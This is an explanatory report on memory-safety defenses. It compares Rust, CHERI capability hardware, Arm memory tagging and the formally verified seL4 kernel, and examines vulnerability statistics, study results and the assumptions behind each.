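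The flaw, another one in Binder, shows how a safety comment can fail. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-68260* reproduces the comment, which justified an unsafe operation that removes an item from a linked list. The operation was supposed to be safe on the grounds that the item was either in that list or in none, so no other thread could be changing its pointers at the same time. But the item could be in a different list, and two threads could then corrupt the pointers. Kroah-Hartman said the flaw could only cause a crash. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) gives it a score of 7.8, which is based on an attacker also being able to read and alter data.

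A later Binder flaw involved memory that the kernel manages for other programs. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43434*, the driver could look up a region of memory just after someone had closed it and put another at the same address. A local attacker could then write to pages that should have been read-only. Rust's rules govern references inside a program, but the compiler can't use them to determine which region the kernel has placed at an address.

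Counting the December flaw would double Vander Stoep's estimate for Rust to 0.4 flaws per million lines, which hardly affects the comparison with C.

### How the total can fall while old code stays

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, yet the number of vulnerabilities was falling. Google attributes this to the age of the vulnerabilities. People gradually find and fix the flaws in existing code, so if developers stop adding new ones, the number remaining should shrink even if nobody rewrites that code.

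In Google's model, the same fraction of the remaining flaws disappears each year. If a flaw survives for *L* years on average, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*). A project that adds 100 memory flaws a year, with an average lifetime of 2.5 years, will settle at about 250 hidden flaws, with people finding 100 a year. If it then writes all its new code in a memory-safe language, about 34 of the 250 will remain after five years, and people will be finding about 14 a year.

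By Google's figure for Android and Chromium, five-year-old code would have about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues implies a slower decline, by a factor of 3.4, corresponding to an average flaw lifetime of about four years.

Because a real company can't switch overnight, Google simulated a gradual change in which the code base doubles every six years and new development takes ten years to move to safe languages. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing. This suggests that a company gains most by writing new code in safe languages, since new code contains most of the flaws. Google said companies don't need to throw away or rewrite all their old C and C++.

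### What the decade-old bugs mean for this argument

The calculation takes the average lifetime only from flaws that somebody has found, so old code could look safe because earlier tools had already found everything they could. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, argues that a new search technique can overturn every estimate of how many flaws remain, as modern fuzzing did and as AI is doing now. Gaynor, who works at Anthropic, concludes that companies should prioritize removing whole classes of flaws over repairing flaws faster.

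Vulnerability records from 2026 somewhat support this worry. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that monthly reports of severe flaws that were already at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025. The sample included the Linux kernel, Windows and open-source packages.

Most of that increase came from the general surge in reports of both old and newer flaws. Among records where the flaw's age is known, the share of old flaws rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for just 2 to 3% of records, and the count includes flaws of every class. Few records include the tool that found the flaw, so AI's part in the increase is also uncertain. Still, the rising share suggests that earlier searches had missed old flaws more often than new ones.

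The record of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggests that flaws can also last much longer than Google assumes. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in 2026 that one flaw had been found after 24.97 years and that curl's vulnerabilities are eight years old on average when reported. If eight years were the average lifetime in Google's formula, five-year-old code would have about half as many flaws per line as new code, instead of about one-seventh. But curl is a mature project, and the flaws found in projects that add little new code tend to be older.

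This makes it less certain that old code will become safe by itself within a few years, which is the second half of Google's argument. The number of hidden flaws may be larger than the formula implies, and attackers can use the same AI tools to find them. The case for writing new code in a safe language is still as strong, because such code adds almost no new memory flaws.

Finding flaws faster can also help, because each one that developers fix is gone. Annual counts would then rise for a while even as the code improved. There is no sign yet that the supply of flaws is running out. Lbath and colleagues saw none in the code they could date, and the graphs of curl's bug fixes in Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) had not begun to fall by April. Developers also have to keep up with the reports, and in the programs that Lbath and colleagues examined, outside maintainers had fixed only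 5 to 26% of the flaws sent to them in bulk.

Android may soon provide a better test. Google's November 2026 security update fixed 216 Android vulnerabilities (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). The 2024 figures imply only about 150 for that whole year, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the updates also include chip makers' components. If many of the newly found vulnerabilities are memory errors in old C and C++ code, memory errors could again make up a larger share of Android vulnerabilities without any failure of Rust.

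Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for 15 proposed defenses, and only memory-safe languages get a "strong" rating. But that rating is based on the same Android figures, and they note that it concerns new code. Most of the world's exposure is in old code. Cybersecurity Dive cites an FBI and CISA finding that more than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages. Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ in active use, and in 2024 Rebert and Kern expected that rewriting all of it would remain impractical.

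Companies can still replace the old components that attackers reach most easily. Chromium, for instance, now uses Rust to read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, all of which can come from a hostile website. For the rest of the old code, the main options are to translate it automatically into a memory-safe language or to run it on hardware that checks memory accesses.

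## How many attacks does CHERI capability hardware stop?

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a set of processor extensions that check every memory access a program makes. The University of Cambridge and SRI International started the project in 2010. Developers can recompile existing C and C++ code for CHERI after changing a small part of it. CHERI stops nearly all attacks that depend on an out-of-bounds access. Published estimates of the share of all past vulnerabilities it would have stopped range from about a third to 70%, depending on which flaws the researchers counted and whether the system also guarded against misuse of freed memory.

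### Pointers that carry their own limits

On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number, so any code can compute a number and use it as an address. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* notes that attackers exploit this every day. CHERI replaces the pointer with a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a piece of memory and grants limited rights to it. On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes up 128 bits. Half hold the address, and the other half hold mainly the bounds of the memory the capability may reach and permissions such as reading, writing or executing.

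One more bit, the validity tag, records whether the capability is genuine. The hardware keeps the tag where no program can address it. If a program overwrites any part of a stored capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the result can't be used as a pointer. An attacker therefore can't forge a capability, even by writing the correct 128 bits.

When the machine starts, the processor creates a few capabilities that cover all of memory. The operating system derives smaller ones from these for each program, and the program's memory allocator derives still smaller ones for each object. Instructions can narrow a capability's bounds or remove permissions, but any attempt to widen the bounds or restore a permission clears the tag. Since no instruction can add rights, no sequence can either, and a program can reach memory only through capabilities it started with or later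 received.

*CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024), the designers' account, reports machine-checked proofs that two versions of the instruction set enforce key properties of this kind. The proofs cover the rules for what each instruction does, so they apply to a chip only if it implements those rules correctly.

### An overflow of one byte

A researcher who writes as roundofthree ran a version of the web server nginx on CHERI hardware. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated bug-finding systems, had planted vulnerabilities in this version. The server also crashed on a harmless-looking request, which exposed a flaw not on the organizers' list.

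The faulty code copies an email address from the request. For "test@test.com", it allocates a 13-byte buffer and receives a capability whose bounds cover positions 0 to 12. It writes one character at a time and moves the capability's address forward after each. After the last character, the address is at position 13, just past the end. CHERI permits this because C programs often hold such pointers without accessing memory through them. The code then tries to write a zero there to mark the end of the text. Position 13 is out of bounds, so the processor stops the program before the write happens. On an ordinary processor, the zero would have overwritten the byte after the buffer.

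The software determines how tight the bounds are. nginx takes large blocks of memory from the system and divides them up itself, so roundofthree had to change that code to give each piece its own bounds. Otherwise the capability would have covered a much larger region, and the stray zero could have been within bounds. The trusted base therefore includes the memory allocators, the compiler and the kernel as well as the processor.

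### Revoking pointers to freed memory

Bounds don't stop a use-after-free, because the old pointer still has valid bounds for the freed block. CHERI systems handle this in software, through revocation. The allocator puts each freed block in quarantine. From time to time, a sweep of the program's memory invalidates every capability that points to a quarantined block. The sweep can find them all because tags distinguish pointers from other data with certainty. The allocator reuses the block only after this sweep. In the earlier example of a server that frees a customer's record, the old pointer would stop working before an attacker's message could take the record's place.

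A simple sweep would pause the program for seconds at a time. Microsoft describes several ways to shorten the pause. The hardware can mark the pages that contain capabilities so that the sweep can skip the rest, which helps because about 80% of heap memory typically holds text, images and other data without pointers. Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, can also let the program run during most of the sweep and intervene when the program loads a capability from a page that hasn't been checked yet.

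Until the sweep, the old pointer can still access the freed block. Three of the planted nginx flaws were use-after-free bugs, and none caused an immediate trap at the faulty access. roundofthree argued case by case that revocation would defeat a takeover, although one flaw could still leak information. Revocation also doesn't cover the stack, where functions allocate and release memory too often for quarantine to be practical.

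### Dividing a program into compartments

Capabilities can also confine part of a program. A compartment is all the memory a piece of code can reach through the capabilities it holds and any further capabilities stored in that memory. An image decoder, for instance, might receive capabilities only for its input and output. An attacker who took over the decoder could not address the rest of the program. Browsers get a similar effect by running components in separate processes, but processes have high overhead, so programs use few of them.

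One misplaced capability can undo the separation. If trusted code links a list inside the compartment to a list outside it, code in the compartment can follow the link. In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this happens in two operating systems adapted for CHERI. They assumed that an attacker already controlled one library in a program and found four ways out of its compartment. Some used the dynamic linker, which loads libraries and holds capabilities to all of them. Others involved searching memory for capabilities that earlier code had failed to erase. Each capability the team found led to more, and in their final demonstration a malicious library obtained the main program's private key.

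The team forged no capabilities. System software had left real ones within the library's reach. Better software can correct this, but the defense is much weaker than the one against overflows, because the processor can check a bound but cannot check whether a program meant to share a capability.

### What the studies counted

In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar assessed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. They concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. *An Armful of CHERIs* later gave figures of about 43% with spatial safety alone and almost 70% with revocation added.

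That later post describes the 43% as a share of all vulnerabilities submitted in 2019, but the original analysis covered only memory errors, as Watson and colleagues also say. If memory errors made up about 70% of Microsoft's cases in 2019, as in earlier years, CHERI's spatial safety would have stopped about 30% of all cases, and adding revocation would have raised that to about half.

*Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, presented by Li, Zhang and colleagues at the ACSAC security conference in 2025, examined 439 recorded vulnerabilities of every kind, 338 from Linux and 101 from FreeBSD. At least two people classified each one by its cause and effect.

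| Effect of the flaw | Flaws | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Use-after-free | 113 | 0 | 113 |
| Use of uninitialized memory | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Double free | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Access-control and other specification violations | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource leaks, hangs, panics and other | 63 | 0 | 0 |
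| Total | 439 | 154 (35%) | 267 (61%) |

The lower total is for the software that existed. CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD adapted for CHERI, offers revocation to ordinary programs but not inside its kernel. Kernels allocate and free memory very often (Linux does so for every network packet), and Li and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether revocation can be practical there.

Even the 35% figure may be too high. The most common invalid pointer is the null pointer (address zero), and an ordinary kernel usually crashes when it uses one, as a CHERI kernel does. Without the 60 invalid-pointer flaws, the totals would be 21% and 47%. However, these percentages weight every flaw equally, and the flaws CHERI blocks include the most dangerous. Out-of-bounds writes are a classic way to gain control of a kernel, whereas resource leaks and hangs mostly let an attacker disrupt it.

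### The comparison with Rust

Li and colleagues could use an earlier analysis of Rust to compare it with CHERI on 234 of the Linux flaws, all in device drivers. They estimate that Rust would have blocked 84%, against 70% for CHERI with revocation and 38% for CHERI without it. Rust's rules on ownership and initialization account for much of the difference. Of 51 flaws caused by mistakes about an object's lifetime, Rust would have prevented 50 and CHERI with revocation 30. Of eight caused by missing initialization, Rust would have prevented five and CHERI one.

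Developers have to rewrite drivers in Rust to get its protection, but they often need to change only a couple of lines in each driver for CHERI. Adapting the core of the FreeBSD kernel to CHERI took seven months. CHERI's checks also apply to code whose safety a compiler can't verify. A flaw in unsafe Rust code can give an attacker access to all of the kernel's memory, but on CHERI hardware the same code could reach only the memory its capabilities cover.

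### Claims and tests by CHERI's supporters

UKRI, the British research funding body, helped pay for Morello through its Digital Security by Design programme. UKRI's *Digital Security by Design (DSbD) programme outcomes* reports that CHERI stops 70 to 100% of past memory-safety vulnerabilities, depending on the software. This is the programme's assessment of its own results. The summary doesn't explain how the projects chose the flaws or decided that CHERI had stopped them, and its headline claim uses only the top of the range.

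The nginx experiment is more informative because the people who planted the flaws didn't know about CHERI. Davis (2026), who helps develop CHERI, reports in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* that it mitigated all 13 planted flaws that could occur on FreeBSD. A fourteenth was in code that exists only on Linux. All the flaws were memory errors, so the result supports a high success rate within that class but doesn't show what share of all vulnerabilities the class makes up.

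CHERI's bounds check also stopped an overflow in libwebp, an image library. Attackers had used the overflow to install the Pegasus spyware before the library's developers knew about it, and researchers discovered it in 2023. By then, Davis's colleagues had already compiled libwebp for CHERI, without changing its code, as part of an experimental version of the Chromium browser.

CHERI also stopped an overflow found by a language model. In March 2026, FreeBSD's developers published a warning about CVE-2026-4747, a stack buffer overflow in the kernel's code for securing remote requests. It could let an attacker take over the machine from the network. CheriBSD contains the same code. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that a Cambridge researcher studied the public exploits and reproduced their first step, the overflow. The processor stopped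 the write before it could corrupt any memory.

The test did not include the later steps of the attack, but they all depend on the overflow, so refining them would not make the exploit work. An attacker would need another flaw. The kernel can't recover from the trap, however, so the machine restarts. Davis counts this as a reduction in severity from critical to high, since an attacker could still take the server offline.

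### What gets past CHERI

A capability grants access to memory, but it doesn't stop a program from misusing memory it is allowed to access. One of the FreeBSD flaws in Li and colleagues' study was a missing permission check, which let a privileged process in a "jail", an isolated environment, change its root directory to one outside the jail. Every pointer involved was valid, so CHERI's checks would not have stopped it.

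Some overflows stay inside a single object. Suppose a record holds a 64-byte name followed by a field that marks the user as an administrator. A capability for the record covers both, so an overlong name can change the field. The compiler can prevent this by giving the name its own narrower bounds, a benefit seen with one of the planted nginx flaws. But C programs often use a pointer to one field to step back to the containing record, and narrower bounds would prevent that too. Stricter protection therefore means more work for developers adapting old code.

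Other gaps come from how kernels and languages work. Some FreeBSD drivers call a function that returns a capability to all physical memory. Li and colleagues counted 401 uses of this function in CheriBSD, of which developers had limited 107 to a single page. CHERI distinguishes pointers from ordinary data but not from pointers to other types of object, so type-confusion bugs remain possible.

CHERI's basic rules don't cover side channels, though *FRESCO* (2026) lists side-channel resistance among the extensions researchers have explored. Physical interference is outside the designers' threat model. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) simulated an attacker who can flip chosen bits in the hardware or make it skip a check. One or two faults were enough to allow overflows, use-after-free and hijacked control flow. The simulation assumes the attacker places every fault exactly, so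 it gives the minimum number of faults and doesn't measure how hard they would be to cause on a real chip.

Faily (2025) warns in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, a study for the UK's defence laboratory, that stopping a program could be a safety hazard, depending on what the software does. The teams in the study worked on drones and vehicles, among other things. CHERIoT, a design for small embedded devices that began at Microsoft, can instead abandon the faulty compartment and return an error to the code that called it. The rest of the system can keep working only if that code can carry on without the result.

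The CHERIoT project has compared its design with MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. It considers eight irrelevant to embedded devices, among them SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Recompiling the software stops six, and the system's design makes another five easier to avoid. CHERIoT does not stop the remaining six, which are mostly failures of access control.

### Memory tagging offers weaker protection on more devices

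Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) is designed to catch the same errors with far less disruption. It gives every 16-byte chunk of memory one of 16 "colors" and stores a matching color in unused bits of the pointer. If the colors differ when the program uses the pointer, the hardware reports an error. An allocator can always give neighboring blocks different colors, which reliably catches an overflow from one block into the next. A stray pointer to another block has a 1 in 16 chance of matching if the colors are random.

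Pointers are still ordinary numbers under MTE, so an attacker who learns the right color doesn't have to guess. The attacker can build a pointer with that color, and the hardware will accept it. CHERI doesn't rely on a secret that an attacker could learn. It closes the class of out-of-bounds accesses wherever software sets the bounds correctly, while tagging is mostly a mitigation.

Apple built its Memory Integrity Enforcement on Arm's tagging and introduced it with the A19 and M5 chips. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt the macOS kernel's memory on an M5 with this protection switched on. The exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Claude Mythos Preview helped find the two flaws and develop the exploit, but Calif says human expertise was needed to get around the protection. The work took six days, from April 25 to May 1.

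Apple had spent five years on the system, which Calif says was never meant to be hacker-proof. Calif withheld the technical details until Apple could fix the flaws, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether the team learned the colors or avoided the checks, or whether CHERI would have stopped the attack. In a later assessment, reproduced by mjtsai (2026) in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, ironPeak still calls Apple's protection "a real improvement". Tagging also has much better coverage, because it was designed to run nearly all existing programs without recompilation and Apple sells it in ordinary laptops.

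### What CHERI hardware people can buy

The first CHERIoT chip, ICENI, came back from the factory in early 2026. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by a co-founder of the chip's maker, SCI Semiconductor, describes a microcontroller that runs at up to 250 MHz. That is fast enough for sensors and industrial controllers but far too slow for a phone or server. By September the company had more than £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and they are small for the chip industry.

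Morello is fast enough for a desktop system, but Arm made only a limited number of research boards. For other large computers, CHERI is still at the design stage. RISC-V International, which maintains an open processor standard, is standardizing a version of CHERI. According to AsiaBSDCon (2026) materials, several 64-bit designs are nearly ready for manufacture.

When Morello appeared, Microsoft identified the main obstacle to adoption: nobody wants to modify software for processors that few people use, or to sell a processor without software. Much of the software now exists. In one trial, Watson and colleagues adapted about six million lines of desktop programs in three months of staff time by changing 0.026% of the lines.

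Counts of changed lines understate the work. Faily followed 15 teams that spent up to a year moving defence-related software to Morello. One team had to change only 39 lines to build a library of more than 200,000 lines, but teams sometimes took a long time to find the lines to change. Missing packages, outdated instructions and unstable boards delayed them further. A common build tool also broke because it used pointer size to tell 32-bit machines from 64-bit ones and could not handle 128-bit pointers.

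Microsoft says that security technologies rarely reach wide use if they slow programs by more than 5%. Watson and colleagues measured a 5.7% slowdown on a retuned version of Morello and estimate 2 to 3% for a mature design. Those figures cover only spatial protection and exclude any slowdown from revocation. They are also averages, and programs that store many pointers may slow down more. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) points out that doubling the size of every pointer halves the number that fit in the processor's cache.

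Davis and others are moving CHERI support from CheriBSD into FreeBSD so that companies do not have to depend on a research system. They want to include it in FreeBSD 16. They plan to add revocation for ordinary programs last, between March and June 2027, because it is among the more disruptive changes.

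## What does the seL4 proof rule out, and what does it assume?

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unrestricted access to the hardware. It keeps programs apart, so one fault in the kernel can expose everything on the machine. CHERI can stop a kernel at the moment of a memory error, but the machine then has to restart. In 2009, researchers proved that the C code of seL4, a small kernel from Australia, does exactly what its specification says, so memory errors never happen in the proved code. According to its maintainers, nobody has found a defect in that code since. People have found several defects in the parts the proof leaves out.

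### A kernel small enough to prove

seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only what has to run in privileged mode, such as switching between programs, controlling their access to memory and passing messages. Device drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs on top of it. The kernel described in *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, compared with tens of millions of lines in mainstream operating systems.

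A kernel's size strongly affects how hard it is to verify, because its parts depend heavily on one another. Heiser (2026), in an overview also titled *seL4*, says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. The designers also avoided features that are hard to reason about. For example, seL4 ignores interrupts except at a few chosen points, so no other code can change its data halfway through an operation.

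Unlike testing, a proof covers every input. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2010), in a shorter account of the project, give this example:

```
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
```

Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run both branches without error. The line still divides by zero if x is 0 and y is −1, or if x is −1 and y is 0.

### A toy refinement proof

The seL4 proof shows refinement, meaning that a detailed program does only what a simpler description allows. Suppose a toy kernel has eight slots for running programs. Its specification describes the unoccupied slots as a set called *free*. To allocate a slot, the kernel must return −1 if *free* is empty, and otherwise remove any one slot from *free* and return its number. The C code uses an array instead of a set:

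```
int allocate(void) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++) {
        if (used[i] == 0) {
            used[i] = 1;
            return i;
        }
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The proof must connect the array to the set with the rule that slot *i* is in *free* exactly when `used[i]` is 0. It must then show that if the rule holds before a call, the specification allows what the C function does, and the rule holds again afterwards.

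If the function returns 3, for instance, then `used[3]` was 0, so slot 3 was in *free* and the specification allowed that choice. The function has also set `used[3]` to 1, which matches removing slot 3 from the set. If the function returns −1, it found no zero in the array, so *free* was empty. Every call preserves the rule, so the argument covers any sequence of calls, provided the rule held at the start.

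The toy specification allows any free slot, and the code takes the lowest. seL4's specification similarly lets the scheduler pick any program thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread, and a more detailed layer fixes the order of priority.

### From the specification to the processor

The 2009 proof has three layers. The top layer is an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does. The middle layer is an executable specification with the data structures and algorithms. Klein and colleagues generated this specification from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The bottom layer is the C code. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. They used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people guide the argument and the software checks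 every step.

The proof holds even if the programs running on the kernel are faulty or malicious. In the model, a program can change any memory it has access to in any way, and can call the kernel with any arguments.

In 2009 users had to trust the compiler that turned the C code into machine code. The seL4 team has since built tools that compare the compiled kernel with the C code and prove that the two behave alike. Where these tools apply, a compiler error that altered the kernel's behavior would make the comparison fail.

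The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. About nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The proof came to 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Isabelle lets people mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* dates the removal of the last "sorry" to July 29, 2009.

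Later changes to the kernel require more proof work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke many properties that the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Heiser puts the proofs at well over a million lines today. AI may reduce the effort, since Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports machine-written proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

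Verification also found 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had found before it began. Most were simple mistakes, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable. For example, one check compared a value with zero to see whether an interrupt was waiting, but Arm's interrupt controller uses 255 to signal that there is none.

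### Classes of error that one theorem excludes

Suppose the toy function used `i <= 8` instead of `i < 8`. With all eight slots taken, the loop would read `used[8]`, which is outside the array. Such a read has no meaning in the formal model of C, so the proof that the function returns −1 would fail. A write outside the array would also make the proof fail, because it could change memory that the specification requires to stay the same.

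The tools generate a small proof obligation for each risky operation, such as proving that a pointer isn't null. The team had to meet these obligations to finish the main proof. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* lists the kinds of error the proof rules out, including buffer overflows, null-pointer errors, pointers to the wrong type of data, memory leaks and arithmetic overflow. The team also proved that every call to the kernel finishes, so a program can't make the kernel loop forever.

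The seL4 proof gives a stronger guarantee than a memory-safe language does. A Rust program that computes an out-of-bounds array index halts when it reaches the bounds check. The proof shows that the seL4 kernel never computes such an index, so the kernel needs no check and never halts for that reason.

Use-after-free takes more work to exclude. seL4 controls access with capabilities, as CHERI does, but it keeps them in its own memory and checks them in software. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to an object there. It keeps a tree that records which capabilities derive from which. The team proved that every object in use has a capability, and that any capability for an object inside a block sits below the block's own capability in the tree. So if nothing sits below the block's capability, the block contains no object in use. The kernel can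 therefore check that one place in the tree quickly instead of searching the whole system.

### Isolation between programs

A kernel could follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification allowed one program to read another's secrets. The seL4 team narrowed this gap by proving that the specification enforces integrity, meaning that a program can't change data without authorization, and confidentiality, meaning that it can't learn information without authorization. These properties then also hold for the code.

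With these properties, a system can run unverified software safely alongside critical software. An attacker might exploit a buffer overflow in an audio driver and silence the sound, but couldn't use the driver to alter a separate braking program. This works only if the designer assigns capabilities correctly. If the audio driver holds a capability to write to the braking program's memory, the kernel will let it write there.

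The confidentiality theorem has stricter conditions. It applies only between groups of programs that the scheduler keeps apart. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP* that it also requires users to disable delivery of device interrupts to programs, because seL4 doesn't isolate one group's interrupts from another's. Drivers then have to repeatedly check their devices for events, which is impractical for many systems.

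### Processors and configurations in 2026

The proofs apply to particular combinations of processor and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with more recent announcements from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, and the result in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021).

| Configuration, on one core | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
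|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with new real-time features | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

No seL4 proof yet covers a kernel that runs on several cores, which nearly all phones, laptops and servers need. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules proofs for a multicore design to be finished in the third quarter of 2028. On x86, the usual processor type in PCs and servers, the proof also excludes hardware support for virtual machines.

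Even on a covered processor, the proof applies only if the kernel's settings match a verified configuration. In 2024 the seL4 Foundation counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified, and it has since extended support to all its Arm platforms. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, and that a system built on a verified kernel is not necessarily secure. Military systems and electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO use seL4, but it runs on only a small share of the world's computers.

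### What the proofs assume

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the trusted base in unusual detail. It includes about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, which handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct control of the hardware. It also includes about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The proof begins only once the kernel is in memory and in a correct initial state.

The proof assumes that the processor behaves as the model predicts, so it no longer applies if someone tampers with the processor or runs it outside its operating limits. Caches hold copies of recently used data, and the proof assumes without verification that managing them never affects the kernel's behavior.

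Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor's protections. The proof assumes that these devices are absent or behave properly, because a faulty driver could tell its device to overwrite the kernel. The foundation says that anyone who wants the guarantee to hold must verify these devices' drivers. Many machines have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the verified configurations don't take it into account.

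Users must also trust Isabelle to have checked the proof correctly, though a small separate program can recheck it. The seL4 Foundation considers a false assumption about the hardware much more likely than an error in Isabelle's checking.

The largest known gap is timing. Suppose two isolated programs take turns on one processor and share its cache. If the first uses a lot of memory, it pushes the second program's data out of the cache, and the second program's next reads take longer. The first program can therefore send the second a message one bit at a time by using either a lot of memory or a little. The confidentiality proof doesn't rule this out because its model of the processor doesn't include time.

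Researchers at UNSW Sydney have designed ways for seL4 to prevent such leaks, a goal they call time protection. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) shows that they were still working on the proof in June. Murray and van Oorschot note that the scheduler the team introduced for the existing confidentiality proof might have created some timing channels.

### Attacks by outsiders

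The best-known test of seL4 took place in HACMS, a research program on hack-resistant vehicles that the US defense agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Boeing moved the mission computer of its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, to seL4. A team of professional attackers started with control of the part of the system that ran the camera and had six weeks to break out of it. By DARPA's account, they failed to disrupt the helicopter in any way.

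Starting from inside was a fair test because the kernel's main job is to contain a program an attacker already controls. But the engineers had also redesigned other software on the helicopter, so the result doesn't show how much seL4 contributed. DARPA later invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the seL4-based system. These failed attacks are modest evidence about what a better attacker could do.

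### Bugs in seL4

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. The foundation is describing its own product, but the code, the proofs and the release notes are public. The count covers only departures from the specification, so a mistake in the specification itself would not appear in it.

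The foundation has found defects in every kind of unproved code, including the boot code. The security flaws below come from its release notes, *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Fixed | Flaw | Affects a verified configuration? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Null-pointer crash on multicore Arm with virtual machines | No |
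| November 2025 | Kernel crash on x86 with virtual machines | No |
| July 2026 | Attacker's code runs in the kernel on x86 with virtual machines | No |
| July 2026 | Kernel crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm | Yes |
| July 2026 | One thread can overwrite another's register value on Arm with virtual machines | Yes |

None of the five flaws was in proved code, but the cache flaw could still crash the kernel. A program with enough authority could remove a page of memory from use and then ask the kernel to clean the cache for that page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still available, and crashed when it tried to access it. Klein and colleagues had proved that the kernel could never crash if their assumptions held, but one of them, that cache operations do no harm, was false in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm. The two standard toolkits for building seL4 systems don't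 give programs the authority that the attack needs.

The register flaw resembles one from more than a decade earlier. Shortly after the team finished the confidentiality proof in November 2012, Anna Lyons discovered that seL4 failed to clear a piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could in principle use that state to signal to another. Murray and van Oorschot explain that the kernel never used this state itself, so the model didn't include it. The flaw affected the processor for which the team had proved the kernel correct. According to Barry (2026), the recent confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm had to deal explicitly with some registers whose contents can survive a switch.

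Later in 2026, version 17.0.0 fixed more flaws outside the proofs, including a number that Anthropic had reported.

### Errors in other verified systems

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In 2011 Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and checks whether the results behave the same. If they don't, at least one compiler has made an error. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs across the compilers they tested.

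Csmith's developers used about six CPU-years to test CompCert. The seL4 Foundation quotes their finding that CompCert's 2011 development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. Csmith had earlier found such errors in CompCert's front end, which first processes the C program and which the proof did not then cover. The CompCert result is better evidence for proof than the attack on the helicopter, because the same tool, used in the same way, found wrong-code errors in every unproved compiler it tested.

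Verified distributed systems, which run on several machines and must keep their data consistent, have done less well. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three in 2017 and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the file system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

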